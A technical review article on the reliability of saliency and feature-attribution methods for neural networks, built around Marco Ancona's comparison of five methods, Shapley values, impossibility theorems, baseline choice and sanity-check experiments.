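# What Marco Ancona's results imply about the reliability of saliency explanations

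## Saliency maps and the five methods that Ancona compared

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a film review, into one or more output numbers, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. An attribution method gives each feature of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a number for how much it contributed to one of those outputs. This number is called the feature's attribution. A saliency map shows all the attributions in the shape of the input, usually as a heatmap with red where a feature raised the output and blue where it lowered it.

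Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the term "saliency map" for the output of one particular method. They computed the gradient of the score, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes, and plotted its absolute size. Bright pixels are those that need to change least to affect the score most. When Simonyan and colleagues used these maps to locate objects in a public competition, their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner. Their network had been trained only on image labels, without object outlines, so the result shows that the maps carry information about where objects are. Computer vision researchers now often use the term for maps made by any attribution method.

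People want saliency maps to do more than show where a network is looking. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, asked whether an image classifier recognises the object itself or relies on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the output at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but left a ball in view, the classifier's answer changed from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball". Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, intended their heatmaps for experts who have to verify a decision. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, wanted to help with debugging and to show doctors which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, so that they could allow for the model's weaknesses.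 Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, list the evaluation of AI safety among the purposes of explanation. All of these uses require a map that describes the network correctly, and one that only looks sensible to a person could do harm.

### Why a map is hard to check

Nobody has a list of the true attributions to check a saliency map against. Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray, and the map highlights a corner of the film where there is no lung. The network may rely on a mark that one hospital prints in that corner, in which case the map is correct and has exposed a serious fault. But the same map could appear if the network used the lungs and the method attributed the prediction to the wrong pixels.

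Sundararajan and colleagues found problems with the obvious tests of attribution methods. One test alters the highest-ranked pixels and checks whether the score falls, but the score may fall only because the altered picture resembles nothing in the training data. Another measures how much of the attribution lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object, but a network may really use the background, as with a cabbage butterfly whose map also highlighted the leaf. They could not think of an empirical test that separated errors in the model from errors in the method, so they used axioms, which are properties that any acceptable method should have.

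Marco Ancona worked on the same problem at ETH Zurich. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Ceolini, Öztireli and Gross (2017) compared five methods and proved that some of them coincide under certain conditions. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) proposed a fast approximation to the Shapley value, which is a feature's average effect on the output over all orders in which features could be added. Ancona's doctoral thesis followed in 2020. The ICLR paper is motivated by the need for trust in fields such as autonomous driving, medicine and finance. It does not discuss AI safety separately, so any lesson for safety checks is an inference from its results.

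Both papers reject judging saliency maps by eye. People tend to favour the map that matches their own idea of how to do the task, so they mark down a method that accurately shows a network doing it differently. The 2019 paper calls such comparisons "dangerous", because a network may have found patterns unknown to the expert, or may rely on a correlation that isn't causal. With no known correct explanation to compare against, Ancona and colleagues chose exact Shapley values as the reference. They computed these for a network that rates the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 inputs, which took 262,144 network evaluations per patient record, and scored other methods by their distance from those values. This measures how well a method approximates Shapley values, but it cannot show whether the Shapley value is the right explanation.

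Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, still find no consensus on what a correct explanation is, and note that methods give inconsistent attributions for the same model and input. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for explanation methods, the usual metrics give only a rough idea of how methods compare.

### The five methods

In the formulas below, $S(x)$ is the score being explained, $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$, and $R_i$ is that feature's attribution. The baseline $\bar{x}$ is a reference input that represents the absence of features and is often all zeros.

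Gradient times input is the simplest of the five:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient × Input multiplies each feature's value by the gradient of the score with respect to that feature. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpreted the product as a linear estimate of how much the score would drop if the feature were set to zero.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, replaces the slope at one point with an average of slopes:

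$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, in practice over 20 to 300 points. The attributions add up to $S(x) - S(\bar{x})$, a property known as completeness.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and works backwards. It gives the output unit a "relevance" equal to the score and hands this down through the layers. In the variant called ε-LRP, the relevance $r_i$ of unit $i$ comes from the units $j$ in the layer above it:

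$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ji}}{\sum_{i'} z_{ji'} + b_j + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{i'} z_{ji'} + b_j\right)}\, r_j$$

Here $z_{ji}$ is the signal that unit $i$ sends to unit $j$ (its activation times the connecting weight), $b_j$ is the bias, a constant that unit $j$ adds, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A unit that supplied 30 per cent of the total arriving at $j$ receives 30 per cent of $j$'s relevance. The relevance that reaches the input layer is the attribution. Bach and colleagues defined the general approach as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, including ε-LRP.

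DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, also works backwards but passes down differences. One first runs the baseline through the network and records every unit's activation. The output unit starts with $S(x) - S(\bar{x})$, and the version with the "Rescale" rule, the one in Ancona's comparison, continues with

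$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ji} - \bar{z}_{ji}}{\sum_{i'} (z_{ji'} - \bar{z}_{ji'})}\, r_j$$

where $\bar{z}_{ji}$ is the signal from $i$ to $j$ when the network receives the baseline. Each unit gets credit in proportion to how far its signal has moved from that reference level.

Occlusion-1 needs no gradients and no backward pass:

$$R_i = S(x) - S(x_{[x_i = 0]})$$

Occlusion-1 sets one feature to zero, runs the network again and records the drop in the score. It is slow because every feature needs its own run. The method is a version of Zeiler and Fergus's, which covers part of the image with a grey square, but with the square shrunk to a single feature. The size of the square affects the map. When Ancona and colleagues tried grey squares of several sizes on one photograph, the map centred on the main subject only with the larger ones.

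Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with a single input to show a weakness of plain gradients, and the same network shows the differences. Its output, $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1.

- Gradient times input gives 0, because the slope at 2 is zero.
- ε-LRP gives 0 as well. The network's one hidden unit is inactive at this input, so the constant 1 in the last layer accounts for the whole output and absorbs all the relevance.
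- Integrated gradients gives 1: the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, and the average of 0.5 times the distance of 2 makes 1.
- DeepLIFT gives 1, since the change in the hidden unit explains the entire change in the output, and only $x$ feeds that unit.
- Occlusion-1 gives 1, the output at 2 minus the output at 0.

The better answer in this example is clearly 1, because only one feature could have raised the output. When thousands of features act together, no answer is obviously better, and the three methods that agree here can disagree.

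### Two questions that a map can answer

Some saliency maps disagree because their methods measure different things, not because any of them is wrong. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model of a person's capital after ten years, $C = 1.05 \cdot x_1 + 10 \cdot x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums placed in two investments. If the person invests 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 dollars in the second, the final capital is 115,000 dollars.

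The slopes are the returns on each additional dollar invested, 1.05 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ is almost ten times better for someone with more money to invest. Multiplying each slope by the sum invested shows where the 115,000 dollars came from: $x_1$ contributed 105,000 dollars and $x_2$ contributed 10,000. (The paper prints 1,000 for $x_2$, which is a slip, since its own total requires 10,000.) Ranking the investments by contribution therefore reverses their ranking by return per dollar, though both rankings are correct.

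Ancona and colleagues call an attribution *local* if it describes how the output responds to very small changes to the input, and *global* if it describes what a feature contributed compared with a baseline. A global attribution still describes one output for one input, not the model's behaviour in general. The absolute gradient of Simonyan and colleagues is local. All five methods above are global, and for a linear model such as this one, they give identical figures when the baseline is zero.

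The distinction between local and global attribution matters when inspecting a system for faults. A local attribution helps to find the smallest input change that would alter a classifier's output, which is how attackers construct adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that cause gross errors. But it can give a near-zero value to a feature the decision depends on if the score has levelled off at that point, as in the one-input network above. An inspector who wants to know whether a decision depended on an improper feature needs a global attribution, and a plain gradient map can be misleading for this purpose.

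### Why global methods need a baseline

A feature's contribution depends on what it is compared with. Sundararajan and colleagues trace this to the way people ordinarily assign blame, since people who name a cause have in mind how things would have gone without it. The investment example implicitly compares the investments with having invested nothing. If the comparison were instead with having 95,000 dollars in $x_1$ and nothing in $x_2$, the same $x_1$ would have contributed only 5,250 dollars, less than $x_2$.

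No pixel value plainly means "nothing" the way zero does for money. A network expects a number in every input position, and a position can't be removed without retraining the network. The usual solution is to replace the pixel's value with one that stands for "absent". But as Ancona and colleagues point out in an appendix, any such value is also a legitimate input, so a pixel that was originally black looks the same as one that was replaced with black.

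Ancona and his colleagues use an all-zero baseline, which they call "reasonable, although arbitrary". If a network has no biases and its nonlinear functions all pass through the origin, an all-zero input produces exactly zero for every class. Networks with biases often come close to this in practice. This is a reason to choose a baseline whose output is near zero, since one can then read the attributions as shares of the whole score. But many other inputs may also produce an output near zero, so the argument doesn't single out the all-zero input.

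The image that a zero baseline represents also depends on how the pixels are scaled. Shrikumar and colleagues used zeros for handwritten digits because zero was the background in their images. Ancona and colleagues scaled their digits so that the background was −1 and the pen stroke 1, which makes zero a mid-grey that is neither background nor stroke. A background pixel in Shrikumar and colleagues' images equals the baseline, so it receives an attribution of exactly zero however the network uses it, whereas under Ancona and colleagues' scaling it can receive a large one.

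For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues used the background frequencies of the four letters as the baseline, or averaged the results over shuffled copies of the sequence. For images, another option is to average over plausible contents of the missing patch, though Ancona and colleagues judged this extremely slow and only marginally better than using a fixed value. A baseline can't be avoided, since even gradient times input and ε-LRP, which have none in their formulas, implicitly compare with zero. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) extend this point to every method that divides a score among features, and ask researchers to state the baseline whenever they publish a heatmap.

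## What has been proved about attribution methods

Ancona and colleagues proved that ε-LRP and DeepLIFT are both gradient calculations with one substitution, although neither method's rules contain gradients. Their other main result is a limit on all methods that give each feature a single number.

### Why some methods produce the same map

Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, multiplies the weights and slopes along each path from an input feature to the output, then adds up the products. Each unit on a path sums its weighted inputs and its bias into a total $z$ and outputs $f(z)$, where $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The unit's slope is $f'(z)$.

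Under Proposition 1, one obtains ε-LRP by replacing every slope $f'(z)$ in gradient times input with the ratio $f(z)/z$. The proof goes layer by layer. The output unit starts with relevance $f(z)$, and a unit below it that sends the signal $wx$ receives the fraction $wx/z$ of that relevance. The product is $(f(z)/z) \cdot wx$, exactly what backpropagation would give with the ratio in place of the slope, and the same step works at every layer further down. (The proof ignores the small number ε.) Proposition 2 does the same for DeepLIFT, with a ratio that compares the unit's state on the input with its state on the baseline:

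$$\frac{f(z) - f(\bar{z})}{z - \bar{z}}$$

Here one multiplies the result by $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ instead of $x_i$.

Proposition 3 follows from comparing these ratios. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, for which $f(z) = \max(0, z)$. Its slope and $f(z)/z$ are both 1 when $z$ is positive and both 0 when $z$ is negative, so ε-LRP equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, as two groups had already shown in 2016. The second part of the proposition concerns networks that have no biases and whose nonlinear functions satisfy $f(0) = 0$. In these networks, an all-zero baseline leaves every unit at zero, so the DeepLIFT ratio becomes $f(z)/z$ and DeepLIFT equals ε-LRP.

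Together, the two parts imply that three methods give identical attributions in a ReLU network without biases. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions too. Multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the total at every unit by the same number, so no unit switches on or off along the line from zero to the input. The gradient is therefore constant along that line, and its average, which integrated gradients uses, equals the gradient at the input.

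These equivalences make agreement between methods weaker evidence that a saliency map is accurate. If an analyst explains a ReLU network with ε-LRP and checks the map against gradient times input, the two will match perfectly whether or not the map describes the network well, because both methods perform the same calculation. To confirm the map independently, the analyst needs a method that could give a different result.

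Outside these conditions the methods can differ sharply. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, has a value of about 0.5 at $z = 0.01$, so the ε-LRP ratio there is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues suspected that such ratios explain why ε-LRP concentrated its attributions on a few features in their sigmoid networks. DeepLIFT, in this formulation, can lose completeness where a network multiplies two signals, as some networks for text do. In Ancona and colleagues' example, $\max(0, x_1 - 1) \cdot \max(0, x_2)$, the output at (2, 1) is 1, but DeepLIFT gives 1 to each feature, a total of 2. Integrated gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25, which sum to 1.

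### A worked example

Attribution methods can disagree even on a network with a single ReLU unit. Let the score be $S(x) = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, with input (1, 0.5) and a baseline of zero. The score is 0.5, and setting either feature to zero reduces it to zero.

Both slopes are 1 at this input, so gradient times input gives (1, 0.5), and ε-LRP must give the same result because the unit is a ReLU. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline. The unit is active only for the last third of that path, so the average is 1/3. DeepLIFT also gets a factor of 1/3, because the ReLU's input rises by 1.5, from −1 to 0.5, while its output rises by 0.5. Occlusion-1 gives 0.5 to each feature, since removing either one reduces the score to 0.

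| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum | Sensitivity-1 | Sensitivity-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | no | no |
| ε-LRP | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | no | no |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| Occlusion-1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | yes | no |

The last two columns refer to sensitivity-n, the property that for every set of $n$ features the attributions add up to the change in output when that set is removed. Sensitivity-1 requires an attribution of 0.5 for each feature. Removing both features also lowers the output by 0.5, so sensitivity-2 requires the two attributions to total 0.5, and no pair of numbers can meet both requirements.

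### Proposition 4 and a correction to it

According to Proposition 4, the five methods satisfy sensitivity-n for every $n$ if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task. In that case all five give the same attributions, as in the investment example.

The core of the result takes two steps to derive. Sensitivity-1 leaves no choice about the attributions: each $R_i$ must equal the drop in score when feature $i$ alone is removed, which is the Occlusion-1 score. Sensitivity-n for larger $n$ then requires, for every set $T$ of features,

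$$S(x) - S(x_{[x_T = 0]}) = \sum_{i \in T} \left( S(x) - S(x_{[x_i = 0]}) \right)$$

The effects of removing features separately must add up to the effect of removing them together. The argument assumes only that a method gives each feature one number, so it also applies to methods that nobody has invented yet. Ancona and colleagues explain the problem as a lack of degrees of freedom. A model with 18 inputs has 262,143 possible sets of features to remove, but a map has only 18 numbers to describe the effects of removing them.

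However, "only if linear" is slightly too strong. The published proof assumes that every nonlinear model has two features whose separate removal effects don't add up to the effect of removing both. A counterexample is $\max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2)$, which is nonlinear because each term has a kink at zero. At the input (2, −3) the score is 2, and all five methods give the attributions (2, 0), which match the effects of removing either feature or both. The attributions also match the removal effects at every other input.

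An attribution method can satisfy sensitivity-n for all $n$ at every input only if the model is additive, meaning that it is a constant plus a separate, possibly nonlinear, function of each feature, with no interaction between features. Even then, not all five methods are guaranteed to satisfy it. For $x_1^2 + x_2$, gradient times input attributes $2x_1^2$ to the first feature, twice the effect of removing it, while integrated gradients and Occlusion-1 give the correct value.

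The size of the unavoidable error depends on the model. In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) studied simple polynomials in which features multiply each other, giving each feature a single score. Even with the best possible scores, the total mismatch between scores and true effects, added up over all subsets of features, grew exponentially with the number of features. They also proved that scores for groups of features can bring the error to zero, with at most one group for each term of the polynomial. In the worked example above, a single score of 0.5 for the pair would describe every case correctly. However, someone has to find the right groups, and a heatmap has no natural way to show them.

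### Shapley values as Ancona's answer

If no method can satisfy every form of sensitivity-n, one has to choose on other grounds. In 2019 Ancona and colleagues chose by axiom and recommended Shapley values. They listed five properties:

- Completeness, as before.
- Null player: a feature that the model ignores gets zero.
- Symmetry: features that play identical roles and have identical values get equal attributions.
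- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- Continuity: nearly identical inputs get nearly identical attributions.

Their Proposition 2 states that only Shapley values have all five properties. The uniqueness result comes from cooperative game theory, where a player is either in the game or out of it, so it applies only to methods that evaluate the model with each feature fully present or absent. Integrated gradients, which also evaluates the model at values in between, has the first four properties but can fail continuity. For the score $\max(x_1, x_2)$, it gives all the credit to $x_1$ at (1, 0.99) and all of it to $x_2$ at (0.99, 1). Shapley values split the credit almost evenly in both cases.

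Ancona and colleagues proposed Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), a fast way to approximate Shapley values without evaluating every subset of features. For a random subset of a given size, the weighted sum that reaches a unit in the first layer roughly follows a bell curve, whose mean and variance have simple formulas. DASP passes means and variances through the network instead of single values, once with the feature of interest and once without it. The difference between the two mean outputs estimates the feature's contribution at that subset size, and the average over sizes estimates its Shapley value. The number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of features, or more slowly if DASP uses only some subset sizes.

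Ancona and colleagues tested DASP on the Parkinson's network, on 200-letter DNA sequences and on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. It came closer to the Shapley values than the fast methods did, and random sampling needed far more evaluations to match it. For the digits, the reference values came from sampling, which took about four hours for 50 images. DASP does not guarantee exact values, however long it runs.

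### What the Shapley axioms leave open

Shapley values also give one number per feature, so the derivation above applies to them. In the worked example, they are (0.25, 0.25), which satisfies sensitivity-2 but fails sensitivity-1.

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) shows exactly how Shapley values divide interactions among features. Any model can be written as a sum of single-feature effects, pair effects, three-way effects and so on. A feature's Shapley value is its own effect plus half of each pair effect it takes part in, a third of each three-way effect, and so on. Different models can therefore have the same Shapley values, and the values don't show whether a feature acted alone or in combination. A feature can even get a value of zero because several of its interactions cancel out. For additive models, Shapley values recover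 each feature's function exactly, however curved it is, which fits the corrected version of Proposition 4.

*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example in which the model is $x_1 + 2 x_2 x_3$, the features are independent with mean zero, and the input is (1, 1, 1). All three Shapley values are 1, but setting either $x_2$ or $x_3$ to zero lowers the output by 2, while setting $x_1$ to zero lowers it by 1. Someone who used the Shapley values to rank the features by how much the output depends on each would get the wrong ranking.

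Shapley values also depend on what counts as a feature. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) considered adding an exact copy of a feature to the data, using the version of the method that infers absent features from those present. If a model outputs 1 only when A and B are both known, and 0 otherwise, A and B get 1/2 each. Once B has a duplicate, their formulas give A 2/3, and B and its copy 1/6 each, although the model's predictions do not change. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of one model could differ for this reason if a harmless-looking feature duplicates a sensitive attribute.

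### A theorem about local behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any attribution method that is complete and linear, there is no general justification for taking a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, or a zero to mean that the feature makes no difference. Many people read attributions this way. The paper cites a clinical-trials study that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival. A method is linear in this sense if, in an additive model, it gives each feature the attribution that the feature would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-value methods.

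The theorem concerns how the output responds when one feature moves within a small interval around its current value. It covers any rule that uses the attributions to decide between two candidate behaviours, such as "rises" and "falls". The rule's worst-case rate of detecting the second behaviour is no higher than its worst-case rate of false alarms, so by this measure it does no better than a coin toss.

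The result depends on two assumptions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the small interval, as an all-black image normally does. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

The proof fixes the model's behaviour near the input and changes it elsewhere. Take one feature with value 1 and baseline 0. One model is $S(x) = x$. The other climbs from 0 to 1.2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls with slope −1, so that it passes through 1 at $x = 1$. Both models go from 0 to 1 between baseline and input, so completeness gives both an attribution of 1, even though the first rises near the input and the second falls. Linearity extends the construction to more features, because the other features can contribute nothing.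 Bilodeau and colleagues show that this construction can produce any attribution, whatever the model's local behaviour.

This is a worst-case result, and a trained network might never take such a shape. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For a simple family of one-feature polynomials with random coefficients, they proved that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. Using 20 test examples per dataset, they asked whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They determined the true answers by moving the feature up and down by up to a tenth of its range.

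SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests evaluated single pixels, whereas people usually read a heatmap by region, so the image results are weaker evidence about ordinary use than the tabular results. The theorem extends to groups of features.

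This theorem applies to Shapley values, which Ancona came to recommend partly because they satisfy completeness, a property the proof uses. The theorem does not contradict Ancona's results, since Shapley values are global attributions and the theorem concerns a local question. But it rules out using a global attribution as a reliable guide to local behaviour.

### Where the plain gradient succeeds

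The plain gradient gives the right answer to questions about a model's behaviour in a small enough neighbourhood of the input, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods can still fail on such questions. How small the neighbourhood must be depends on the model. Their proposition, as printed, fixes its size before the model is chosen, which can't work for all differentiable models. Whatever size is fixed, a function can be flat at the input but climb steeply within the neighbourhood, and it then has the same gradient at the input as a constant function.

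Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved a general form of this difficulty in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models one still considers possible, by a standard measure from learning theory. A model's gradient at a point is not informative if all one knows is that the model is differentiable. It becomes informative if one also knows that the model has small gradients and little curvature, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones.

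A more direct approach is to query the model itself. Bilodeau and colleagues consider testing whether an output depends on ten pixels where a watermark appears, assuming the output can never change by more than the input does. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a dependence more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. But someone must already suspect those ten pixels, which limits the test's use in searching for hidden faults.

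### Rankings of correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking follows the model's own attributions, and a stable ranking stays the same after retraining. A complete ranking places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties, which is a different meaning of "complete" from the one above.

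The proof takes four lines. It assumes that two correlated features have one order of importance in one trained model and the opposite order in another. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. The significance of the result depends mostly on whether the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it does for common training procedures, but for neural networks only if training leaves one feature dominant in each correlated group. They found unstable attributions in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

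They also say Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is wrong, because integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The theorem concerns attributions averaged over many inputs, so it does not directly apply to a saliency map for one image. It also does not settle whether an attribution is correct for the network that produced it. An inspector examining one deployed system does not need attributions to be stable under retraining, but a doctor who wants to learn from a model which of two related symptoms matters more does need this, because the next training run may reverse the answer.

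## What controlled tests show about saliency maps

Proposition 4 shows that no method can satisfy sensitivity-n for every $n$ when features interact, but it does not give the size of the errors in trained networks, which Ancona and colleagues measured. Other researchers have since tested whether saliency maps change when, and only when, the model changes.

### Ancona's measurements

For each input, Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random sets of $n$ features, set the features in each set to zero and recorded the change in output. They then calculated the correlation between these changes and the summed attributions of the removed features, and averaged it over about 1,000 inputs per dataset. They did this for values of $n$ from one to about 80 per cent of all features.

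Two types of network, each in four versions with different nonlinear functions, classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Another network classified small photographs from CIFAR-10, and Inception V3, a much larger network, classified photographs from ImageNet. A simple network and an LSTM, which processes words in order and multiplies signals inside its units, classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

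Occlusion-1 by definition perfectly predicts the effect of removing a single feature, but its correlation fell steadily as $n$ grew in every experiment. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT work better for larger sets, and they gave nearly the same results everywhere except in the LSTM, where DeepLIFT loses completeness. ε-LRP failed in networks with sigmoid or softplus units (softplus is a smoothed ReLU). In some cases, such as a simple MNIST network with tanh units, gradient times input tracked Occlusion-1 more closely than the other gradient methods did. All the methods agreed in the simple IMDB network, with correlations close to the maximum for almost every $n$, so that network must treat each word almost independently.

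The gradient methods did worse on Inception V3, where they often got the sign of an attribution wrong and produced heatmaps full of fine-grained noise. So in a large image network, the colour of a single pixel in such a heatmap is weak evidence of whether that pixel raised or lowered the score.

Correlation is also a more lenient standard than sensitivity-n. Multiplying every attribution by ten doesn't change the correlation. Adding the same amount to every attribution doesn't change it either, because all the sets in one comparison have $n$ features. A method could therefore reach a correlation of 1 even if many of its attributions had the wrong sign.

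Ancona and colleagues also examined one MNIST image, a zero. Integrated gradients gave high attributions to the empty space in the middle of the digit, which looks sensible, while Occlusion-1 gave a more scattered map. They then removed pixels one at a time, following each map's ranking. Occlusion-1's order changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from integrated gradients had the larger effect. Their explanation is that removing one pixel from the middle has little effect while its neighbours are intact, but removing many together has a large effect. The number of pixels removed therefore affects which map looks better.

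### The choice of baseline

Ancona and colleagues "removed" pixels by setting them to zero, which was mid-grey in their digit images, so removing the empty pixels inside the digit filled its hole with grey. A different replacement value would have changed both the attributions and the effects of removal that they were meant to predict.

The worked example from the previous section shows how much the baseline can matter. For $S(x) = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at the input (1, 0.5), integrated gradients gives (1/3, 1/6) with a baseline of zero. With a baseline of (1, 1), the first feature already has its baseline value, so it gets 0. The second falls from 1 to 0.5 while the slope stays at 1, so it gets −0.5. The feature that had the larger attribution now has none, and the other's attribution has changed sign. Both answers are correct because they explain the score of 0.5 relative to different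 baseline scores, 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

The baseline matters in trained networks too. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares integrated gradients with two variants on 500 ImageNet photographs. It scores faithfulness, which is how well attributions predict the effect of changing the input. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph (higher is better). The three methods also ranked in a different order for each baseline.

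### Shifting the inputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, proposed a requirement called input invariance. If recoding the input doesn't change the model's behaviour, it shouldn't change the saliency map either.

They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 (black background) to 1 (white stroke). They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. If a unit in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$, changing its bias to $b - w \cdot m$ cancels a shift of $m$:

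$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

All later layers receive the same signals as before, so the two networks have identical outputs and gradients for every digit.

The plain gradient and Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU, gave identical maps for both networks. Gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave different maps. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gave identical maps, because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which moved from 0 to −1 along with the digits.

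These failures are another form of the baseline problem. An input of zero in the new coding corresponds to $-m$ in the old one. Here $m$ is −1, so the zero baseline represents a black image before the shift and a white image after it. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline on the second network gives the same attributions as it would with a baseline of $-m$ on the first.

The same thing happens in the worked example when we subtract 1 from both features. The input becomes (0, −0.5) and the score becomes $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 + 1)$. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline now gives (0, −0.5), as it did before with the baseline (1, 1). All five of Ancona's methods now give this result, although they disagreed in the original coding. Agreement between methods can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice about how to scale the data.

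A uniform black baseline no longer works if the shift varies from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues added a picture of a checkered box to every digit and adjusted the biases to match. The box appeared in the maps from integrated gradients with either baseline. Next they drew a cat by hand and calculated the shift that would make gradient times input produce that cat for one chosen digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat also appeared in the maps from integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. A person would notice a cat in an explanation of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues doubt that anyone would notice a similar manipulation in audio or text.

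*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) calls the comparison unfair because the black baseline moved with the data and the zero baseline did not. When the zero baseline moved by the same amount, the maps agreed. They must agree for any constant shift, including the checkered one, because the difference between input and baseline stays the same. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) states a more general form of this property as an axiom. For example, converting a model from Fahrenheit to Celsius should not change the attributions as long as the input and baseline still represent the same temperatures.

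The reply is correct that integrated gradients fails the shift test only when someone keeps zero as the baseline after the shift has changed what zero represents. But gradient times input and ε-LRP have no baseline setting to correct, and an analyst who doesn't know how a network's developers scaled its inputs can't tell what zero represents. Passing the test is also little evidence that a baseline is good, since any baseline passes if it moves with the data.

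### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether a saliency map changes when the model does. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of them. This network had memorised its training images and did no better than guessing on new ones. If a method gives similar maps for a trained network and a randomised one, its maps are useless for debugging the trained network.

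The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backprop failed the test with random weights, because its maps barely changed however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. That result does not count against any of the five methods Ancona and colleagues compared, since they had left out Guided Backprop because it was designed only for ReLU networks.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception V3 had been given random weights. But when the comparison kept the signs of the attributions, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. In the maps for the networks trained on shuffled labels, the digit was also still recognisable, but the signs changed.

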